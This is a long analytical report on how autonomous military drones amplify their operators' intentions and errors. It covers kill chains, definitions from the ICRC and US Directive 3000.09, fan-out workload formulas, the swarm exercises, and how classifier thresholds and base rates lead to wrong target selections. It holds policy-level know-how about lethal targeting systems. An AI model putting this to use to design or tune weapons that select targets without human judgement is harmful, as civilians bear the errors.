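# How far autonomous drones amplify the intentions and errors of the people who use them

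## Who decides what when a drone attacks

A military drone is an aircraft with no crew on board. Most armed drones are still controlled by a person who steers by radio, watches through the camera and chooses what to hit. Autonomous drones do some of this work themselves, and the most autonomous do nearly all of it. A person launches the drone towards an area, and its software finds something there to strike. One human decision can therefore do more good or harm. If a soldier gives forty drones the description of a vehicle, that single choice can lead to up to forty strikes without anyone checking each one first.

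### The steps of an attack

Every attack follows roughly the same steps. A person or a machine has to find a possible target, identify it, decide to attack it, strike it, and then assess the result. Military writers call this sequence a kill chain.

With a remotely piloted drone, people do all of this. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, reports that one hit by a first-person-view drone in the war in Ukraine takes three to six people. A pilot flies this small drone using the picture from its camera, and works with an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack.

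Last-stage guidance automates only the final seconds of an attack. An operator finds and marks a target, and software then steers the drone to it, even if jamming has cut the radio link by then. The Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law sells a last-stage guidance module, the TFL-1, that attaches to other makers' drones. According to the Hindustan Times report *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, prices start at $150, and the firm claims that the module raises hit rates two to five times.

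Ukrainian specialists who examined recovered Russian V2U drones found a small Nvidia computer for running AI software. The variants recovered in late 2025 no longer had the communications equipment that would suggest an operator controlled them. Amy McAuliffe of the University of Notre Dame, who describes these finds in Salon, concludes that the makers configured the drone to select and attack targets with no operator involved after launch.

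A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so that a person directs the group rather than each drone. In January 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed one soldier controlling more than 200 fixed-wing drones, and a researcher at China's National University of Defence Technology said an algorithm lets them plan their own flight paths when jammed. Hindustan Times notes that nobody has independently verified the claim. Even if it is true, it doesn't show that the drones can choose their own targets.

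| Kind of drone | Real system | Find | Identify | Decide | Strike | Assess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted | First-person-view drones of both armies in Ukraine | Crew, through cameras | Crew | Commander | Pilot steers to impact | Crew, usually through another drone's camera |
| With last-stage guidance | Drone fitted with the TFL-1 (Ukraine) | Crew | Crew | A person, who marks the target | Software steers the last stretch | Crew, if another drone can see the spot |
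| Sent to an area to find its own target | V2U (Russia) | Software, inside the area people chose | Software, by comparing the camera picture with a description | People settle the description and the area before launch; nobody decides on the particular target | Software | Nobody, through the drone itself, if it carries no radio |
| Swarm | The 200-drone swarm on Chinese television (unverified) | The drones share the search | Software, or a person who looks at what the drones send back | Varies: a person may approve each target, a group of targets or only a description | The drones divide the work | The drones or a person, as far as the links allow |

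Coordination among drones is separate from freedom to pick targets, so the swarm is not the next level of autonomy above the V2U. A swarm could coordinate its attack while a person approves every target, and a drone flying alone can pick its own targets.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. It therefore objects to saying that the machine decides, which is how people often describe the V2U's row. The person still decides, but earlier and knowing less. They choose a kind of target to be hit somewhere in an area, sometime in the next hour.

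The last column deserves more attention than it gets. A pilot who hits the wrong truck may see the mistake on a screen before the next flight. A drone without a radio sends nothing back, so the person who launched it may repeat the mistake several times before learning of it from another source.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The two most important definitions of an autonomous weapon depend on what the human does, not on how sophisticated the machine is. The ICRC defines it as a weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A person activates the weapon, which then strikes when its sensors detect something (heat, shape, speed, a radar signature) that matches a generalised "target profile", the description of what it may attack. The user therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger the strike, or exactly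 when and where. A weapon can meet this definition without artificial intelligence, as a landmine does. Software that only navigates, or that only locks on to a target someone has already chosen, does not make a weapon autonomous. The ICRC also excludes decision-support systems, which propose targets or actions to a person.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (reissued in 2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after somebody has switched it on, can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks that somebody has located is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not, because it covers tanks that nobody has yet seen.

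Some homing missiles are hard to classify because they lock on only after launch, when a seeker in the nose switches on and searches the space ahead. The Department of Defense counts these as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the chosen targets. If crews fire the same missile without following such procedures, its software picks from whatever is there. How people use a weapon can therefore matter as much as how it was designed. The two definitions also differ on mines, which the directive excludes.

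The American wording may soon change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. CSIS wants the new text to cover any software that selects targets and directs force, including programs that command other weapons. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) calls only for an update. CSIS has a point, since one program may assign targets to hundreds of drones. Much of the amplification would then happen in that program, and a definition limited to the drone would not cover it.

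Two phrases are often used to describe the human's role. The Congressional Research Service, which does research for US lawmakers, equates "human in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons, where an operator selects the targets, and "human on the loop" with supervised autonomous weapons, where operators watch and can halt an attack. A weapon with a human in the loop doesn't attack without approval, while one with a human on the loop attacks unless someone stops it. The automatic guns that protect warships against incoming missiles work in the second way, with a sailor who can cancel or suspend the firing. This kind of supervision also needs a working link. If jamming cuts the link, the human is out of the loop, even if the weapon is officially classed as supervised.

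Armed forces differ over which arrangement they want, or at least say they want. Ukrainian defence ministry rules require a human to verify targets in the final stages, McAuliffe writes in Salon, while Russian officials use "human control" to mean the ability to alter a system, switch it off or limit its target types. The American position is less clear. A revised US targeting doctrine, reported by Bloomberg in June 2026 in an article that NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, foresees a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was describing current practice, so the reply doesn't necessarily contradict what the doctrine foresees.

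### The three legal duties

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, places three duties on anyone who attacks. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precaution requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify the target and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

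These duties fall on people. The crew of a piloted drone can weigh them for the vehicle on the screen, but a person activating an autonomous weapon doesn't yet have a specific target to assess. The ICRC concludes that whoever activates the weapon must make sure in advance that every strike it could carry out will be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active. It also holds that each selection and engagement of a person or object is a separate attack, and that all of these attacks begin at activation, though it concedes that lawyers disagree about where an attack starts and ends. If the ICRC is right, a person who activates one weapon capable of ten strikes starts up to ten attacks at once and must judge the legality of each before any target has appeared.

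### What amplification means

Amplification is how many uses of force, and how much harm, follow from one human decision, rule or mistake. If one decision launches *n* drones, each able to strike once, and a share *s* of them find something that fits the target profile, then *n* × *s* strikes follow. The total harm is that number times the average harm per strike.

In an invented example, a commander launches 40 drones against enemy vehicles, and 30 of them find a match and strike. If one match in ten is a civilian truck, the launch produces three wrong strikes on average. Suppose the commander instead spends another hour on the profile, removing trucks from it and moving the search area away from a road that refugees use, so that only one match in a hundred is wrong. The average falls to 0.3, or about one wrong strike in every three or four such launches. That extra hour improves all 30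 strikes. If 30 separate crews made the strikes, each would have to take the same care, and some would be tired or in a hurry. Autonomous drones can amplify care as well as carelessness because the software applies the same profile to every drone that carries it.

Weapons that strike without a further human decision existed before drones. Whoever lays a minefield makes one decision that may cause explosions for years. The ICRC calls mines rudimentary autonomous weapons, and armies used them with so few limits that most states eventually banned anti-personnel mines. Unlike a mine, a drone can go and look for its target.

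Autonomous drones can amplify intentions, standing rules and errors. An intention is what a person wants a particular mission to achieve, lawful or not. A standing rule is a permission or threshold that someone sets in advance for many attacks, such as how much civilian harm a commander will accept, and it shapes missions that its author never hears about. An error is something nobody wanted, such as a wrong map or software that mistakes a farm vehicle for an armoured one.

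It helps to distinguish errors, bad rules and bad intentions because they need different remedies. Engineers can test for errors, and superiors can rewrite a rule. Testing won't catch a bad intention, because the weapon is working as its user wished. Somebody has to refuse to carry out the intention or punish the person who had it. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 defines an "unintended engagement" as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. That definition would not cover a drone attack that killed civilians as ordered.

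Drones may also multiply carelessness more readily than care, because software can copy only the care that people manage to write down. Time limits and search boundaries are easy to write down, and the US directive requires weapons to finish an engagement within the time and place the commander intended, or else break it off or ask for more input. Other kinds of care are harder to specify. In an ICRC example, a soldier laying down a weapon and raising both hands can produce sensor readings similar to those of a soldier about to shoulder a weapon and fire. A civilian vehicle may be a lawful target only while it is carrying troops. A drone matching targets to a profile written the day before would probably miss differences that a person on the spot might catch.

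This counts against handing such judgements to software, but it does not show that people make them better in practice. The ICRC itself says that humans already find them complex, and a pilot whose video feed is jammed and who has only a few seconds left may do no better than software. The comparison depends on how often people actually exercise the care that software cannot copy.

### How common each level was in late 2026

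CSIS estimates that drones of all kinds now carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. People steer most of these drones. McAuliffe reported in Salon in September 2026 that there are no reliable numbers for drones with autonomous functions, but accounts of their use suggest they are a small percentage of the millions that the two armies have deployed.

Last-stage guidance is the usual form of autonomy, and both sides use it routinely. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. Hindustan Times, which reported the claim, gives no starting number, so the increase could mean a few hundred strikes or many thousands. The claim also comes from a government at war describing its own weapons.

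Drones that find their own targets are much rarer. Russia reportedly fielded one, the V2U, in early 2025. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukraine had used such a drone in occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it. He gave no date for the strikes. Older reports of fully autonomous quadcopters near Bakhmut are even less certain, according to Salon, because other reports suggest that operators had programmed them beforehand. Specialists also disagree about how to classify the July 2026 strike in Zaporizhzhia. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it fully autonomous targeting, while McAuliffe calls it a less comprehensive form.

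Some of the confusion is about what "autonomy" means. CSIS states both that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. These statements are consistent if "end-to-end" means that a drone takes a goal and works out everything else, including its route and how to attack. A drone can meet Directive 3000.09's definition of autonomy and still fall well short of that. According to McAuliffe, swarms that hunt together and change their behaviour as they communicate are the next step in the war and not yet part of it.

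Outside Ukraine, autonomous weapons are used within tighter limits. Most weapons that meet the ICRC's definition operate where there are no civilians, typically against missiles, radars or warships, and almost all have a human supervisor who can step in. The ICRC sees armed forces loosening those limits.

Autonomous attacks will be hard to count more accurately because a drone with last-stage guidance and a drone that picks its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer, and differ only in their software and in what a person did before the strike. Public information does not always establish how far humans took part in an attack, according to Anews. The strongest evidence comes from computers that investigators recover from the wreckage and can read. If the computer burns, or its makers have encrypted it, an autonomous attack may never be counted as one.

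## How autonomy extends one operator's reach

An operator's reach depends on how many drones one person can direct, how many successful strikes each drone makes, and how far (or how long) the drones can work without a radio link. Multiplying these gives a rough index of reach. A hypothetical pilot flies one drone at a time, hits with one drone in five, and loses the link beyond 10 kilometres. With better software, the same pilot directs five drones, hits with two in five, and can strike 20 kilometres away. The largest single gain is fivefold, but the index rises twentyfold (5 × 2 × 2).

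The index is crude. It understates the gain from greater distance, because doubling the distance quadruples the area in which a strike can land. Its factors also overlap, since last-stage guidance raises the hit rate partly by keeping a drone on course after jamming has cut the link. Still, improvements in different parts of a drone multiply one another, which is easy to miss when looking only at the size of the swarm.

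### Distance and hit rates

A piloted drone has to stay fairly close to its pilot because of the radio link. High-definition video from small drones can degrade suddenly after a few kilometres, according to *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026), a commentary from RUSI, a defence research institute in London, although newer transmitters reach 10 kilometres or more. Last-stage guidance lets a drone fly farther from its pilot. *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the Pentagon recently ordered 14,000 drones from the American firm Neros. The firm says its winning model has this guidance.

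Larger aircraft have extended an operator's reach further. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology in the United States, ran a programme called CODE in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating military operations, reports that some of the programme's trials took place without communications or GPS. Drones that can operate without communications can work farther from their operator, but the operator cannot call them back while contact is lost.

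Makers' claims about hit rates are harder to use. The Fourth Law says its TFL-1 module raises hit rates two to five times, but the size of the benefit depends on the starting rate. A fivefold gain is possible only if crews previously hit with 20 per cent of their drones or fewer. If they started at 10 per cent, a crew would need between two and five drones for each hit instead of ten. A maker could also report a higher rate than crews experience by leaving out drones that crash or get lost before anyone marks a target. Ukraine has reported a tenfold rise in successful AI-guided strikes, but that figure doesn't show what share of drones hit, and crews may have launched far more of them.

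A higher hit rate also doesn't mean that the target was the right one. If a crew marks a civilian truck by mistake, better guidance makes the drone more likely to hit it.

Coordination can also raise the number of successful strikes per drone by stopping several drones from chasing the same target. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an article reprinted from The Economist in 2026, describes a simple version in the Russian V2U. Each drone has wings of a different colour, and the colours set the order of attack. A red drone might take the highest-priority target and an orange one the next, but if the orange drone's camera shows that the red one is missing, the orange one takes over its target. The method is cheap and needs no radio, but a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may wrongly move up the order and cause those behind it to do the same, so one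 fault can affect several drones.

### How many drones one person can attend to

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can run at once. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023), in which Northrop Grumman engineers describe their own swarm system, traces the measure to work by Olsen and Goodrich in 2003. Fan-out depends on neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time (NT) is how long a drone can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person must spend on the drone to set it going again.

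The formula follows from a single round of attention. The operator spends IT on one drone, which then runs alone for NT. In that time the operator can turn to other drones, each of which also takes IT, so there is room for NT/IT of them. Adding back the drone that the operator started with gives the fan-out:

FO = NT/IT + 1

If each drone can run alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the operator can serve six others before the first needs help again. The fan-out, or the number of drones one operator can handle, is therefore seven.

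This assumes that operators switch between drones instantly. In practice a drone may wait while the operator notices that it needs help and works out what it was doing. Call this waiting time WT. If the operator can do nothing else useful in the meantime, each visit takes IT + WT instead of IT, and the formula becomes:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

With 10 seconds of waiting, each visit takes 30 seconds and the fan-out drops from seven to five. A clearer screen that removed those 10 seconds would let the operator handle two more drones without any change to the drones.

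The formula can also show how long each drone must run alone for one person to handle a given number. If one person serves 100 drones at 20 seconds each, every drone has to run alone for 1,980 seconds, or 33 minutes, while the operator deals with the other 99. If each visit adds another 10 seconds of waiting, the time rises to almost 50 minutes. The small aircraft in the American exercises described below had batteries that lasted 10 to 20 minutes, so many would have had to land before their turn came.

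An armed drone's neglect time, and therefore its fan-out, depends on what counts as acceptable performance. A drone that selects and strikes its own target needs no attention after launch, so its neglect time lasts for the rest of its flight and the fan-out becomes very large. But this measures only how much attention the drone needs to keep working. If a person has to look at every target before a strike, the drone needs attention once it finds one, and the fan-out falls.

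### Commanding groups instead of drones

Swarm designers avoid the 33 minutes by having the operator command groups instead of single robots. Taranta and colleagues explain that when robots work independently and a person commands each one, the person's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots. It can grow faster if the person must also coordinate them by hand, as when two vehicles push the corners of a box and the operator keeps switching between them to hold it straight. If software does the coordinating, the operator's effort depends mostly on the number of groups. Someone who divides 100 drones into five groups and spends 20 seconds on each needs every group to run alone for only 80 seconds at a time.

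DARPA tested this idea in a programme called OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), which considered swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Julie Adams, a computer scientist who worked on one of the programme's two main teams, compares the commander to an American football quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments to it.

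CCAST, the system her team used, had a menu of such plays, which the team called tactics. A commander could order the swarm to survey a building without naming any vehicles. A central program then picked nearby vehicles with suitable cameras. The vehicles planned their own routes, and a fresh drone could take over from one with a low battery. Before each mission, the team also combined many tactics into a multi-phase plan, and the commander could start a phase with one signal.

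Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, quote one commander on supervising a swarm. He said that mission plans were fairly low workload, but that his anxiety was high at the start because "a single signal misstep can have very negative consequences". One signal, which takes hardly any effort to give, may set dozens of machines moving.

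### What the OFFSET exercises measured

OFFSET held six field exercises at military training towns in the United States. Adams and colleagues measured the workload of CCAST's two commanders over 12 shifts at the last exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The commanders, who usually took turns, worked inside a building from which they could not see the swarm. They used a virtual-reality headset to move around a three-dimensional model of the town. Their vehicles had to gather information, find a high-value target and secure it, while mock enemies and explosives disabled vehicles.

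On the main measurement days, the swarm had 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones, and the commander handled both in the same way. The 100 robots in the study's title therefore depend partly on simulation. The rival team from Northrop Grumman reports that one user controlled more physical machines, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground, though this is the builders' own account.

The researchers estimated each commander's workload using a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone that picked up speech, and a meter that recorded the noise in the room. Software turned these readings into estimates of mental, physical, hearing and speaking effort, added a figure for visual effort, and combined them every five seconds into a score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload.

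The commanders were over that threshold in 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or 3.1 per cent. Overload occurred in eight of the 12 shifts, but it was unevenly spread. On November 16, when important visitors came to watch, the commander had orders to get every vehicle moving at once and keep as many as possible active. During those 35 minutes, 16 per cent of the estimates showed overload, compared with under 5 per cent after the visitors left.

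Commanders tended to become overloaded when the automation stopped helping. On the visitors' day, many vehicles blocked one another near the launch area, and the commander wrote new orders to free them instead of waiting for them to clear the jam on their own. Workload also rose when commanders had to choose particular vehicles by hand or find out which ones the mock enemies had disabled. The longest period of overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds and came the next day, while the radio network was failing and the team was restarting its systems.

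One commander recalled a worse network problem, when the display showed vehicle positions that were half a minute or more out of date. "We were flying blind," he said, but the team kept giving orders.

These results probably make the system look better than it is. Both commanders had helped to develop it since 2017 and practised with it for several hours a week. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers took the figure for visual effort from an existing model of a person supervising a single aircraft, although commanding a swarm through a headset depends heavily on vision. Stress probably caused an error in the other direction, because it raised heart rate and breathing and so made physical effort look greater than it was. The figure of 3.1 per cent is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of time for which an ordinary soldier would be overloaded. The triggers are more useful,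 because jammed radios and disabled vehicles are common in war, and the conditions that produced overload at Fort Campbell could be normal at the front.

The ratio of one person to 100 machines also leaves out the team members who were not wearing the headset, who changed batteries, watched for safety hazards, ran the central program and passed instructions to the commander. RUSI describes similar support in Ukraine, where each drone operator relies on drivers, engineers, bomb assemblers and specialists in communications and electronic warfare. Autonomy could cut the number of pilots sharply but the total number of soldiers in a drone unit much less.

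### When the swarm grows or shrinks

Swarms in combat change size as drones crash, run out of power or join from elsewhere. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how such changes affect the person watching. They showed 34 online participants seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip. Participants then named its colour and rated their mental workload from one to seven.

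When the number of drones changed only slightly between clips, the previous clip still affected how hard the current one felt. Ten drones tended to feel like more work when participants had just watched 12 than when they had just watched eight, though their accuracy hardly changed. When the number changed by eight, the previous clip no longer affected how hard the current one felt, but participants became less accurate after an increase and more accurate after a decrease.

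If this holds outside the laboratory, an operator who loses drones two at a time gets less relief than one would expect from having fewer drones, and one who receives many reinforcements at once is more likely to miss something. It may well not hold, because the participants only watched, and Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software can do most monitoring, which leaves operators to assign tasks and deal with new problems. They also describe the effects of small changes as modest.

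*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) involved a task closer to real supervision. Six professional drone pilots used a mixed-reality headset to oversee up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The pilots understood well what was happening with five to 10 drones. With more, they stopped trying to follow the whole fleet and reacted to exceptions, such as warnings.

Watching for alerts works well enough for problems the software can detect, such as a low battery or a likely collision, but badly for a mistaken target. If the software identifies a tractor as an armoured vehicle, that error won't trigger an alert, and people tend to assume all is well when they don't get one.

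A limit of five to 10 drones is compatible with OFFSET's 100 because the two studies tested different abilities. The inspection pilots were trying to understand what individual drones were doing, while the swarm commanders were trying to complete a mission. RUSI cites a 2007 study that predicted nobody would reliably control more than five vehicles, even with perfect autonomy, and notes that one person can now control 100. However, the pilots' results suggest that five is still a reasonable guide to how many drones a person can follow closely.

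### What armies use and what makers claim

The systems now in combat are much smaller than the ones in exercises and on television.

| System | Drones under one person | What the person does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasika (Sine Engineering, Ukraine) | Several | Identifies targets and orders strikes | In use; praised by a Ukrainian operator |
| Swarmer (Ukraine), in combat | Three | Finds the target with a scout drone | First success reported in September 2025 |
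| Swarmer, in tests | Up to 25 | Not clear | The company's claim |
| Nemyx (Auterion, United States) | Several | Selects a target | Pentagon video, January 2026 |
| Swarm shown on Chinese state television | More than 200 | Not clear | Unverified |
| CCAST in OFFSET | About 100, some simulated | Starts plans and group tactics | Field exercise with workload measurements |
| Northrop Grumman's system in OFFSET | 174 | Starts group tactics | The builders' account |

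A modest amount of autonomy can extend an operator's reach while leaving the choice of target with a person. In the Pasika system, first-person-view drones fly themselves to an area and circle there until the operator identifies a target and tells them to strike it. In terms of the fan-out formula, circling lengthens neglect time, and the operator no longer spends interaction time on the flight out. A Ukrainian National Guard operator told The Straits Times that the system had stopped massed Russian assaults that might have moved too quickly for drones flown one by one.

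In combat, Swarmer's team has one scout drone and two bombers. The operator finds a target with the scout, and the bombers then engage it automatically. Tests have involved 25 drones, but the radio network that lets drones share data becomes harder to run as the group grows. Largely for this reason, some Ukrainian analysts expect mature swarms of tens of drones to be two or three years away.

In March 2026, Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones over a narrow front. Swarms may have played a role, but hundreds of pilots could also have flown the drones separately. RUSI judges that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. It prefers to describe current technology as "single operator, multi-platform", a term that does not imply that the drones react intelligently as a group.

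The televised swarm of 200 drones under one Chinese soldier could be real. That number is not far above what Northrop Grumman reports from 2021, and launching that many drones along planned routes is easier than getting them to respond together to something unexpected. RUSI notes that Western ideas of Chinese swarms sometimes come from light shows, in which people program every movement in advance. We cannot tell where the televised swarm falls between a light show and a combat system without knowing what the soldier could change after launch.

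### Spoken orders

A person who can speak an order to a whole fleet would need less interaction time than one who works through menus. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Challenge, a competition worth up to $100 million for software that turns voice, text or touch into instructions for a mixed fleet of vehicles. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that competitors go through increasingly complex rounds of live tests, in which evaluators consider whether each entry reduces the operator's workload.

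Two of the successful bids in what appears to be the same contest included an open-source model from OpenAI. *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites unnamed people who said the model would only translate commanders' speech into digital instructions and would have no part in operating the drones or choosing targets. A diagram in one bid placed the model between the human operator and the machines. Even a translation error there could have wide effects, since a misheard place name would go to every vehicle that received the order.

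No results are public yet. The newspaper described a six-month competition, but on November 19, 2026, ten months after the launch, the Pentagon said only that it would release results when the challenge ended, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The Pentagon says the software will cut workload, but the published results will be much more useful if they also cover whether a spoken order reaches the drones with the meaning the commander intended.

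### What "directing" still means

In OFFSET, a commander directed a swarm by choosing a plan, starting its phases and stepping in when something went wrong. The commander could do this without looking at what the swarm acted against. Printed tags, similar to the square codes on packages, stood in for enemies, non-combatants, explosives and the high-value target. When a vehicle's camera read a tag, software looked up what the tag represented and put an icon on the commander's map. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises but found it of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was short and vehicles kept dropping out of contact.

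Using tags made sense for a programme that wanted to find out how large a swarm could get, but it removed the hardest part of an attack, because real fighters and civilians don't wear labels that a camera can look up. Adams and colleagues expect that a system which had to recognise real objects would make more errors and might increase the commander's workload. The exercises show that one person can complete a mission with about 100 machines. They don't show that the person judged each attack, because the researchers measured the commanders' workload and not whether a careful person would have approved each action against a tag.

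Two systems in Ukraine, Pasika and Swarmer's three-drone team, offer a rough comparison. In both, the operator still identifies or finds the target, and the known groups of drones are small. The groups are small partly because of trouble with radio networks, so better networks will probably allow larger ones. But better networks won't give the operator more time to look at each target. An army that wants one soldier to direct 100 armed drones will have to add people to check targets, accept slower attacks, or let the soldier approve a description of targets instead of each one.

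## How an operator's intention becomes a target

A soldier who approves a description of targets instead of each target has to translate an intention into a form that software can compare with a camera image, and part of the intention is lost in translation. The software, or the engineers who built it, will also determine some details that the soldier never thought about.

### From purpose to aim point

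In an invented example, a commander wants to stop shells from reaching enemy guns that afternoon. The shells travel by truck, so the commander sends drones to attack military trucks on a five-kilometre stretch of road between two and three o'clock.

The target profile (military trucks, this road, this hour) specifies what to hit, where and when, but leaves out the commander's reason for the strike. An empty truck driving away from the guns fits the profile, but a farm trailer stacked with shells doesn't. A pilot who knew what the commander wanted could let the truck go and look more closely at the trailer.

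To act on an instruction such as "find military trucks", a drone needs a classifier, which is software that sorts pictures into categories. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, explains that engineers can train such systems on thousands of images, from which the software derives its own rules, so nobody can fully predict what it will do. What counts as a military truck therefore depends on pictures that somebody collected earlier, perhaps in another country or season, and that the commander has probably never seen.

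Andreas Hellander, who runs the Swedish company Scaleout Systems, says in TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* that a model trained in a desert will not work well in a city. He wants to retrain models on fresh data from the front and release several new versions within a day or operation. That would help drones operate in unfamiliar surroundings, but a drone given the same order could then select different objects in the morning and afternoon.

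The classifier gives each object a score for how well it matches the category, and the drone attacks only if the score passes a confidence threshold. Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026) describes a Scaleout demonstration in which the screen shows the name of a military vehicle and an identification score of 89 per cent, and the drone then fires automatically. Whoever sets the threshold decides how much risk of a mistake to accept. If an engineer set it months ago, a commander's order to be careful today doesn't change it.

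If several trucks pass the threshold at once, the software needs a rule for choosing among them, such as picking the nearest, the highest-scoring or the highest on a priority list. The last choice is the aim point, the exact part of the truck to hit. A hit on the engine may stop the truck, while a hit on the cargo may set off the shells, bring down the house beside the road and kill the people inside. The commander in the example gave no instruction about which truck to hit or where to hit it.

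Scaleout and the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors showed most of these steps in Sweden in January 2026 with a loitering munition, a drone that searches an area and attacks what it finds. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, people set the mission's parameters and pressed a button to start it, and a pilot stood by in case something went wrong. The drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle above the other objects, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The whole mission took less than 320 seconds and needed no communication.

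People had still made several of the choices. TecnoAndroid reports that the drone gave priority to the most valuable target that the mission specified, and *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) adds that the drone relied on a map that people had drawn. The software itself found a particular vehicle that fitted the specification.

The demonstration makes it credible that one small drone can carry out all the steps by itself, but it doesn't establish how well the drone would choose targets in a war. The companies were demonstrating their own product, and a test site has few civilian vehicles to confuse with targets unless the testers bring some. Tom's Hardware notes that NATO has not ordered the weapon and nobody has used it in combat.

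### Why a good classifier can choose wrong targets

A classifier can be right about nearly everything it sees and still be wrong about half of what it selects. Suppose drones search an area with 1,000 objects that might be military vehicles, of which 20 really are. The classifier detects 95 per cent of the military vehicles and raises a false alarm for 2 per cent of the others. (All the rates in this section are illustrative and describe no real weapon.)

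The classifier will correctly select 19 of the 20 military vehicles. It will also select 2 per cent of the 980 civilian ones, which is about 20. So slightly more than half of the selected vehicles are civilian, although it classifies almost 98 per cent of the 1,000 correctly. This happens because the low false-alarm rate applies to a much larger group.

If *p* is the share of objects that are military, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of selected objects that are military is:

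*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

People can improve this share by raising the threshold, which lowers both *d* and *f*, or by searching somewhere with a higher *p*.

| Military objects in 1,000 | Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct selections | Wrong selections | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Low | 99% | 5% | 20 | 49 | 29% |
| 20 | Medium | 95% | 2% | 19 | 20 | 49% |
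| 20 | High | 80% | 0.2% | 16 | 2 | 89% |
| 2 | Medium | 95% | 2% | 2 | 20 | 9% |
| 200 | Medium | 95% | 2% | 190 | 16 | 92% |
| 500 | Medium | 95% | 2% | 475 | 10 | 98% |

*Illustrative numbers, with selections rounded to whole objects.*

Raising the threshold from medium to high removes nine in ten wrong selections, but it lets four military vehicles escape instead of one. A commander whose own troops are under attack may not accept that. Moving the search to a place where half the objects are military reduces wrong selections even more without losing any detections, provided such a place exists and the commander knows where it is.

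The share of real targets can also fall during an operation as strikes destroy them. If a first wave destroys the 19 military vehicles it found, and other civilian traffic replaces the vehicles it hit by mistake, then a second wave with the same software, settings and order will select about one military vehicle and 20 civilian ones.

A looser threshold for selecting targets lets more drones find something to hit, but it also produces more wrong selections. A commander who counts only explosions could mistake these additional errors for successful strikes.

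The same arithmetic applies to a score such as Scaleout's 89 per cent. Suppose engineers checked the scores on a set of pictures in which half the vehicles were military, and 89 per cent of the vehicles that scored 89 really were. A score of 89 then means the odds that a vehicle is military are about eight times higher (89 to 11) than they were before it was scored. In the area with 20 military vehicles among 1,000, the odds start at 1 to 49, so the chance that a vehicle scoring 89 is military is about 14 per cent. An operator there who sees 89 on the screen could easily be six times too confident.

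### What people can't easily write into a profile

A drone can also correctly identify an object as a "military vehicle" when attacking it would be unlawful. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, points out that engineers train a model on what a category looks like and never show it the actual object it will attack. Whether an attack is lawful depends heavily on facts about that particular object at that moment.

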